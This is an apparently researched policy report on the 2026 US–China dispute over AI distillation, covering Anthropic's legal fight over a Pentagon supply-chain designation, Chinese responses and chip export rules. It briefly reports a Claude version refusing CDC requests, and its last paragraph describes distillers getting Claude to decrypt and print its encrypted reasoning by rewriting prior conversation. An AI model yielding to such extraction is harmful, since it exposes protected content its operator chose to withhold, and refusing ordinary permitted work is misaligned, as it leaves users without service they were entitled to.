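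Anthropic replied that it has no means of interfering. It delivers a finished model to the Department or a contractor, and afterwards it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behaviour, it would have to train a new version, which the Department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary, and in California it stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation. It also did not dispute that Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had asked about.

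The government still had an argument about future versions. AI models are hard to inspect, so a supplier could build in a restriction that tests would miss. Anthropic openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and in 2025 a commercial version refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. The concern is reasonable, since no test covers every situation a military might face. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. The argument therefore supports testing every supplier carefully, but gives little reason to single out one that had stated its limits openly.

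### Why the courts reached different results

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied heavily on the government's own documents. Michael had written that the risk increased when Anthropic began to behave in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the Department had recorded a concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

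Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. She did not question the Department's right to buy AI from another company.

The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority accepted that Anthropic restricts Claude with "noble intentions" but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case, because the Department has to adopt new versions of Claude and Anthropic's training shapes each one.

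Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government could simply decline to buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs. But declining to buy Claude would not by itself remove it from contractors' systems. The majority thought Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into each contractor's use. It also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because the Department later considered Anthropic's objections and rejected them.

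On free speech, the majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had argued similarly in March that Anthropic's refusal was principled, even noble, but not itself speech.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", she read it as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

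The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, and a company can be "any person" without being "an adversary". They do differ about motive. The majority's explanation fits the timing better in one respect, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Department acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. But it does not account well for Michael's complaints about the press. Lin was also judging Trump's and Hegseth's public statements, where the hostility to Anthropic's views was plainest.

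On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company says the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases is a small sample. No decision had been made public by early December, so the section 4713 designation remained in force.

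### Courts as an audience

Unlike the AI companies that complained about distillation, Hegseth could act on his own claim without anyone's prior agreement, so the relevant audience was whoever could stop him afterwards. His action was also exceptional by Floyd's standard, because he used an anti-sabotage power against an American supplier over its contract terms.

Courts must give reasons based on evidence, so it is easier to tell which parts of a security claim they have accepted than it is with Congress or the public. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison between a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and judges managing the military's supply of AI "during an active military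 conflict". This is close to Wæver's account of security claims, in which the danger takes priority over other questions. Judge Lin also owed the government deference on national security, but she held that invoking national security did not give it "a blank check" to punish its critics.

Trump and Hegseth accused the company of betraying the armed forces, but the appeals court majority described a well-meaning supplier whose product might not work as the Department needed. In Corry's terms, the politicians alleged a threat and the court upheld the designation as a response to a risk. More testing or a second supplier might have been enough to address a risk, but the Department got the full exclusion. If the ruling stands, a government can use this power against a domestic company without persuading a court that the company is hostile.

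Fifteen groups, including former judges, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, filed briefs supporting Anthropic, while only one brief supported the government. The court was free to disregard these briefs, and the people who file them are not a representative sample of the public.

The government acted much faster against Anthropic than against the Chinese developers. It designated Anthropic within a week of the first threat, while concern about relations with Beijing reportedly kept DeepSeek off the Entity List. Anthropic could sue, but unlike Beijing it could not disrupt a summit or restrict trade. This suggests that the consequences of acting mattered at least as much as the size of the danger. The government also did not consistently treat Anthropic as a danger. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and in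 July the White House took its side against Moonshot.

### What other companies can learn from it

A designation can hurt a supplier before any court has ruled on it. In the month before Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the ruling increases uncertainty for all contractors.

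Removing safety limits from the contract would not necessarily protect a company. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning about "manipulation" depends on what a company trains its model to refuse, and every major developer trains its models to refuse something. The government argued in California that Anthropic could secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. A company that signed an "all lawful uses" clause but kept its model's refusals could therefore still fit the majority's definition, although the Department would have less reason to use it.

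The rulings also give companies reasons both to speak publicly and to stay quiet. Anthropic won constitutional protection under Lin's ruling because it had argued its case in public, but she also found that the government had punished it for doing so. A company that refuses quietly may avoid provoking officials, but if they punish it anyway, it will find it harder to show that its speech was the reason.

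Better drafting could remove some of the friction. A supplier could tell the Department in advance which tasks its model will refuse, and agree on emergency exceptions that do not require a telephone call. It could also promise an orderly handover if talks fail, as Anthropic repeatedly offered to do. None of this would settle who has the final say. The Department's bargaining power on that question comes largely from competition among suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. A safety limit is easier to defend if rival suppliers also insist on it, but companies that agreed to do so together might face an antitrust suit.

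## How has China answered?

The day after three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless. A ministry spokesperson said Washington had politicized "a normal technical and commercial issue", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson said that developers everywhere use distillation and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry offered talks but promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

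### An attempt to make distillation ordinary again

The ministry was trying to desecuritize the dispute. If distillation is a neutral technique that everyone uses, a Chinese developer has at worst broken a contract, and Washington has no reason to involve its intelligence agencies. But the ministry also accused the United States of pursuing "technological hegemony" and a monopoly on computing power. That accusation still frames the dispute as a security matter, with the United States as the threat instead of China.

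The claim about American companies is true, as Nvidia's Nemotron models show. But a developer who publishes a model's weights expects others to build on them, and nobody needs a false account to download them. The comparison shows that distillation is common, which the White House had already conceded, but it does not address the complaint about deception.

China's foreign ministry said that the country's progress came from self-reliance. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, points out that the ministry answered none of the specific allegations, including which company had targeted which model and how it had disguised its requests. Stan knew of no rebuttal from the companies either. Their silence doesn't prove the allegations, since a detailed denial would reveal how they train their models. But American officials who believe that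 Moonshot used thousands of false accounts have no reason to change their minds just because distillation is a normal technique.

The ministry made a similar argument on 20 October, after Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry called the order a typical case of "overstretching the concept of national security". It also objected to recent American sanctions over "theft of trade secrets", but didn't name the companies or say whether the alleged theft involved distillation. If the sanctions were for distillation, they would be the first known to be imposed for it.

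### What Chinese scholars make of the American claim

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Centre for International Security and Strategy, published a subtler criticism in April. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026) says that Americans have turned a question of optimisation into one of national security. Her criticism does not depend on the accusations of Chinese theft being false. She writes that beliefs about such theft shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not", which is close to the Copenhagen School's position.

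Xiao's most interesting argument is about the American companies. She describes "embedded coordination", in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still compete in the market but also serve partly as instruments of government strategy. Security, she argues, then gives them a reason to decide who may use advanced AI and to keep out rivals. This describes the cooperation over distillation well but overstates how closely the companies and the government agree. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a security risk when she wrote.

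She warns that "excessive securitisation" could split the world's technology into blocs and leave developing countries dependent on whoever controls the best models. She presents Chinese policy, by contrast, as a possible model for balancing development and risk. Within a week of her essay, Beijing used a national security power to undo the sale of an AI company.

The Fudan scholars who accused Washington of "pan-securitization" also accuse it of double standards. Their example is Composer 2, a coding model from the American company Cursor. Cursor did not admit that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 until developers noticed Kimi's name in the software's responses. The episode embarrassed Cursor, but Moonshot had released Kimi's weights for others to use, and Cursor trained Kimi further instead of copying its answers.

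Fudan University's memo forecasts that American measures against distillation could raise the cost of the later stages of training and leave a shortage of good synthetic data, but that developers will recover by innovating faster. Stopping distillation would not cause a shortage if it contributed almost nothing, so the forecast fits the view that distillation helps Chinese developers but is not the main reason for their progress.

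### Beijing's own securitization of AI

China's leaders treated AI as a security matter long before anyone accused DeepSeek of distillation. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) studied official Chinese statements and concluded that the central government was securitizing AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. China's leaders need permission to break normal rules less than Wæver's state elites do, but they need local officials and private companies to invest in AI and follow national plans.

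Zeng attributes the security language to China's historical anxieties about technology and to the Communist Party's need to preserve its rule. Rivalry with other great powers reinforced both. He also warns that an inward-looking, nationalist policy might damage the industry it was meant to strengthen.

Zeng (2025) argues in *ChatGPT as a security threat* that ChatGPT gave Chinese leaders a new reason to fear losing both the technological competition and control of ideology at home. They regulated generative AI to preserve stability while pushing Chinese companies to catch up. DeepSeek's success then alarmed the United States.

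Domestic order is also prominent in the official texts. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur near one another in Chinese, American and European policy documents from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese documents, *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, was linked to about 29% of the other terms, more than any other word, and most strongly to "stability". The most connected word in the American documents was "risk". Guo and Zhang deliberately kept some links to words such as "safety" that their method would otherwise have discarded, so the results may exaggerate the importance of those words. But they did this for all three sets of documents, and safety or security was the most connected term only in the Chinese set.

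Scholars differ over when securitization began. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) dates the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science policy to 2012, whereas Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of heavy investment in AI and minimal regulation. The two accounts are compatible if, as Zeng argues, the government first used security as a reason to speed up the industry's development. The government's recent measures also restrict what the industry may sell and to whom.

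### The sale of Manus

Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, makes an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks. The company moved from China to Singapore in June 2025, and in December Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. On 27 April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to withdraw from it. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the commission's one-line statement gave no reasons. Meta said the deal complied fully with the law.

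China prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus under foreign investment rules in force since 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) compares these rules to the American system, in which a government committee can recommend blocking foreign purchases on national security grounds. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, believes this was the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign AI acquisition under the Chinese rules. He infers that officials worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff, and that they saw Manus's move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese regulation.

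China's authority over the sale was open to doubt. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes that the rules cover investment within Chinese territory, which Manus had left, and that it was unclear how Beijing could enforce an order blocking the sale abroad. The order still worked. By August, Manus was returning to independence, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). Singapore did not object, and one of its ministers said the country respected the national security considerations of both China and the United States, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

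The measure was exceptional by Floyd's standard, but the commission made no securitizing move, since it didn't name a threat or try to persuade anyone. The case therefore looks more like the bureaucratic securitization that Bigo and Balzacq describe. Trivium China thinks Beijing had reason to act, because otherwise a more important company such as DeepSeek might leave too. But the case also illustrates Zeng's warning, since a founder who expects the government to block a foreign sale may start the company somewhere else.

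### Controls on models and chips

In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporters had to register certain transfers from that day, while public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes both the talks and the proposed controls but does not say that one led to the other.

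China's draft export controls would ban the export of technology that uses AI to write and alter malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Other technologies, such as AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, would need a licence.

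*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a Chinese-language article for Xinhua, reports the commerce ministry's justification for revising China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted. The ministry's spokesperson said that malicious-code technology in the wrong hands could harm both China's national security and the common security of humanity. The ministry named two referent objects, much as Anthropic had in its February disclosure. It also said the revision was routine and not aimed at any country.

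The Chinese draft has wide exemptions, leaving most AI technology free to export and giving open-source releases automatic licences. A company could also let foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, because the ministry does not count this as exporting the model's technology. A foreign developer could therefore buy the model's answers and train on them, a use of API access that American companies complain about. The API exemption is consistent with Beijing's claim that distillation is ordinary commerce, and it would also let Chinese companies keep selling abroad.

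Beijing has been stricter about American chips. Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, but a US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number, but each company had to state how many it wanted and why (The Straits Times, 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*). Officials wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and were concerned about cybersecurity.

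The first H200 chips went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US is thought to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Analysts quoted in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, saw the purchases as temporary relief for companies short of computing power, while self-sufficiency remained the goal.

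### Is this a security dilemma?

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response then seems to confirm the first state's fears. Both can end up worse off even if neither meant any harm. The US and China risk this over AI, because US officials treat Chinese distillation as a reason for more controls, and Chinese officials treat those controls as proof that Washington wants to hold China back. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Bessent was arguing for an American lead, but a Chinese reader could easily take the remark as hostile.

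If the dilemma explained most of Beijing's conduct, Chinese measures should follow American ones and respond to them. The record is less tidy.

| Chinese measure in 2026 | What came before it | Likely domestic reasons | Was it an answer to Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus inquiry (January) and order (April) | The inquiry began before the February disclosures about distillation; the order came four days after the White House memorandum | Keeping technology and founders in China | Not to the distillation claim |
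| Talks on foreign access to advanced models (by July) | US accusations of distillation; Anthropic's Mythos model | Keeping control of valuable technology | Unclear |
| Limits on H200 purchases (July and August) | The US had loosened its own limits on these chips | Protecting Chinese chipmakers | Only indirectly |
| Draft controls on AI exports (October) | The September advisory | Preventing misuse and the loss of core technology | Partly at most, since 17 of the 40 added technologies concern solar power and biomedicine |

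The commerce ministry announced its assessment of the Manus deal on 8 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. That was more than a month before OpenAI and Anthropic made their complaints. The distillation dispute therefore cannot have caused the inquiry, though it may have made the decision stricter.

Older US rules, which have restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies since January 2025, may have contributed to Manus's move abroad, though nobody has shown that they were its reason for leaving. Zhou writes that Chinese start-ups commonly move abroad to reach foreign capital and escape such restrictions, and Manus moved five months after the rules took effect. If the rules did contribute, the episode would be a security dilemma in the full sense, because an American attempt to keep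 money out of Chinese AI would have helped push a Chinese company abroad, and Beijing then intervened to prevent American ownership of it.

The chip purchases fit the theory least well. When Washington relaxed a restriction, Beijing rationed the chips. Chinese officials had learned from the 2022 controls that an American supplier could disappear, so they had good reason to distrust the offer. In November, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China, a day after new American export rules. Companies that had relied on those chips would have been cut off within months.

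Some of the conflict also doesn't fit a security dilemma, which depends on each side misjudging the other. Many supporters of American chip controls openly want Chinese developers to stay behind, and Beijing is right when it says so. Reassurance cannot remove that disagreement. It has a better chance with cyberattacks, because both governments fear what the other's models could do and neither gains if criminals obtain them. According to AsiaOne, the Mythos model worried Beijing and also prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. Those companies may want such models for defence, but they could also be used to attack, and American officials cannot easily tell how they will be used.

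## What has it done to export controls?

The United States began restricting sales of AI chips to China more than two years before anyone publicly accused DeepSeek of distillation. By then the government was already justifying the controls on national security grounds, so the accusation could affect them only by making them tighter, wider or easier to defend.

### From the first controls to the H200

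The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced the first broad restrictions on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One aim was to "strangle the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries", according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. Officials targeted a whole industry, CSIS explained, because China has a policy of making its best commercial AI available to its armed forces, so the United States could not keep chips from the military without also keeping them from companies.

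The first version of the controls had gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* points out that officials underestimated how far developers could get with large numbers of weaker chips. Officials also relied too heavily on a cap on how fast chips exchange data with one another, which manufacturers could evade by understating the speed or making it adjustable after the sale.

The Bureau tightened the rules in October 2023. From 17 November, suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries abroad, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A later round of controls added 140 organisations to the Entity List. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* found that round broadly consistent with the 2022 strategy.

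In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, sorted countries into tiers, and restricted exports of some models' weights. Industry and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, which took another 18 months.

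The next change, in January 2026, made it easier for China to buy chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warned that the sales would help China build better frontier models.

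### Does copying hide the controls' success?

Anthropic had defended the chip controls by attributing much of China's progress to copying. CNAS gives a broader account, in which Chinese developers work around their shortage of computing power by obtaining chips (through smuggling, remote rental and domestic production), by industrial espionage, and by distillation.

Anthropic's argument holds only if the controls keep Chinese developers short of chips and distillation makes up the difference. Comparing data centres is one way to check the first condition. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the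 same power.

The difference is fourteenfold, but it compares only two sites and excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It is still better evidence of the controls' effect than a comparison of chatbots, because the controls restrict hardware. Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months on average, so something must be compensating for the missing chips.

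It is much less clear that distillation is the main cause of Chinese AI progress. Restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies while the Trump administration delayed its replacement rule, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Any progress made with those chips shows that the controls leaked, which is the claim Anthropic's argument was meant to rebut. Chinese advances in model design also explain some of the progress. Because the contribution of each factor hasn't been measured, neither a good Chinese model nor the existence of distillation proves whether the controls worked.

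### Does copying need chips?

A rough calculation shows how far Anthropic was right that chip controls also limit copying. The number of operations needed to train a language model is approximately

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Suppose a Chinese developer had all 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, at Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion tokens, and a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token. Training on the whole collection once would take

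$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (400 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.7 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. An H200 working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, so the job would need about 53,000 chip-hours, or a little over two days on 1,000 chips. Pretraining the same model on ten trillion tokens would keep those chips busy for eight weeks. Reinforcement learning would add more.

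Learning from the copied answers is thus one of the steps that need less computing power. Anthropic is right that chips matter, in the sense that a developer has little use for copied answers if it cannot build a strong model to train on them. But a government would have to cut a company's computing power drastically before the company could no longer train on what it had copied.

One objection is that chip controls may encourage distillation, which Anthropic cites as a reason for the controls. CNAS notes that distillers save on their own chips by using the provider's. That saving is worth most to a developer with few chips.

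The dates fit the objection only loosely. The three American security agencies trace the campaigns to late 2024, two years after the first controls, but OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared at about the same time and gave distillers a new kind of model to copy. xAI also distilled OpenAI's models, even though it had access to Nvidia's chips. A shortage of chips is probably one of several motives for distillation.

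The objection weakens the case for chip controls as a remedy for distillation, but it does not show that the controls are useless. A developer might distil more because of them and still end up with a worse model than it could have trained with unlimited chips. If Washington tightens the controls and the American companies don't improve their defences, attempts to copy their models will probably increase, and it would be a mistake to treat that increase as a reason to tighten the controls again.

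### The rule on overseas data centres

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could usually rent one. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). For example, a Malaysian data centre could import Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a developer in Beijing. The Institute for Security and Technology called such rental "a path of least resistance" around the controls.

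The new rule, in force since 19 November, makes the supply of the chip depend on who will use it. It leaves the old definition of an export mostly unchanged.

| Transaction | Before the rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an advanced chip to China | Licence | Licence |
| Sending one to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere | Licence, since November 2023 | Licence |
| Sending one to a data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies | Generally no licence | Licence, wherever the data centre is |
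| Sending one to another buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Generally no licence | Licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers |
| Renting out a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies from chips already installed | Generally no licence | Operator has 90 days to get a licence or may "face future export restrictions" |

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the data centre requirement protects against use by any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres that operate as a single facility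 count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips between them.

The unit combines a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, with the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips could train the example model on all 400 billion copied tokens in three days. A Chinese developer could therefore do this part of the work without crossing the threshold. The rule restricts pretraining and reinforcement learning much more, because frontier developers use far more chips for them.

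Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt because the Commerce Department does not think they pose the same danger. This exemption may be hard to police. Alibaba runs an online shop and ByteDance runs a social network, but both also train frontier models, and an outside data centre operator may not know which kind of work a customer is doing.

The rule also formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. That control would not have stopped distillers, who don't take the weights. But it was the only part of the export rules written to protect models themselves, and the US government dropped it the same year its officials were accusing China of stealing models.

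### What reasons did officials give?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that foreign data centres had provided a way around existing restrictions, and that the new rule brings remote access into line with physical shipments. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is now the administration's term for AI.) The rule's stated purpose, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". The Commerce Department's announced reasons did not include distillation.

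John Moolenaar, who had spent the spring accusing Chinese companies of stealing American models, didn't mention distillation either. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he welcomed the rule for closing loopholes and protecting "America's lead in the AI race". If the rule's 132-page text mentions distillation, its supporters did not think it worth raising in public.

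A scandal prompted the rule. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the affair. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against Megaspeed, and Commerce, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back earlier to avoid a "blow up" with China.

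The scandal explains the rule's timing better than its content. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* described officials working on the rule in the summer, well before Huang resigned. According to Latham & Watkins, Representative Michael Lawler had already introduced a bill to regulate remote access in 2025, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026. That was a month before OpenAI and Anthropic made their complaints. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024.

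Officials issued the rule without first asking for public comments, a procedure that Johnson notes is often reserved for emergencies. This is weak evidence of unusual urgency, because the first chip controls of 2022 took the same form and the public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, though it is already in force.

### Early effects

A week after the rule took effect, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that two Chinese developers expected delays. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but this person thought the new limits on computing power could delay the release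 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The two delays have separate causes. The rule came into force on the 19th and gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain licences, so it can hardly explain why a model due in November was late. American companies' defences may explain part of that first delay. The second delay is only a forecast, and the rule would cause it.

The evidence that distillation safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 is thin. It comes from one anonymous person, who called the safeguards a partial cause, and companies often miss release dates for very large models. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built its previous release. People close to a Chinese developer may also prefer to blame American obstruction rather than their own engineering. But saying that the safeguards delayed the model comes close to admitting that Z.ai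 relied on distillation, which people close to the company would be unlikely to invent.

If the account is right, it supports the view that distillation gives Chinese developers a real but limited benefit, because losing it slowed Z.ai without stopping it. It also suggests that ordinary measures can work, since American companies' defences apparently affected Z.ai before the US government had penalised anyone for distillation.

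Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the company said the interval could stretch to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. The rule does not go that far, because it allows licences, exempts computing power below the threshold, and does not yet cut off data centres that already serve Chinese customers. How close Moonshot comes to that worst case will depend on how many licences officials grant.

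On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets the model perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If that is true, chip scarcity has pushed the company towards efficiency as well as copying.

The Business Times reported that some data centre operators in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. Lost Chinese business could explain the drop, but so could new supply or weaker demand elsewhere. If American customers take over the capacity, the rule will have moved computing power from Chinese developers to their competitors, and the operators may lose little.

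The countries that host these data centres have not resisted so far. Malaysia said it would not let itself be used to get around export controls, and Singapore confirmed it had investigated false declarations about servers sent through its territory. Both were responding to the Megaspeed affair, and neither had to accept any claims about distillation to do so.

### How much did the distillation claim change?

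On Floyd's test, the November rule did not result from the distillation claim, because the officials who adopted it did not justify it by that threat. They might still have had the claim in mind. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and of using advanced Nvidia servers, possibly through Thailand, and officials were drafting the rule within weeks. Thailand is one of the five countries for which the rule adds licence requirements. Bessent, whose department helped write the rule, had also threatened sanctions in July. The alarm over Kimi K3 may well have sped up the rule.

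Kratsios had made two complaints, and the rule addresses the one about chips. Washington would probably have adopted a similar rule even if nobody had mentioned distillation. The House had already voted to regulate remote access, the Commerce Department had owed the industry a replacement rule since May 2025, and the Megaspeed affair made further delay embarrassing. The Senate bills that Tang describes are also about hardware. They would have Congress review chip licences, have Commerce track chips after sale, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. The proposals based on distillation, such as putting the accused companies on the Entity List for it, have not been adopted.

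The claim has helped supporters defend the controls more than it has changed the controls themselves, since it gives them an answer when a strong Chinese model appears. Even so, the administration did not block H200 sales, and the first deliveries to Chinese companies came a month after Kratsios accused Moonshot.

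## What has it done to openness in research?

The distillation claim barely altered the rules on chips, but it has changed the terms on which American companies let outsiders use their models. Those terms were already tightening four months before the public dispute over distillation began. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace and listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

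### Hidden reasoning

Researchers want reasoning traces as much as distillers do. Lambert mentions on Interconnects that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini. Safety testers also need the traces, because a model can consider doing something harmful and then give a harmless answer.

Anthropic's API now returns Claude's reasoning only as encrypted "thinking blocks". According to *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic help page for developers, the customer's software sends these blocks back with each new message, so Claude can use its earlier reasoning without the customer reading it. Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by rewriting the part of the conversation that came before a block.

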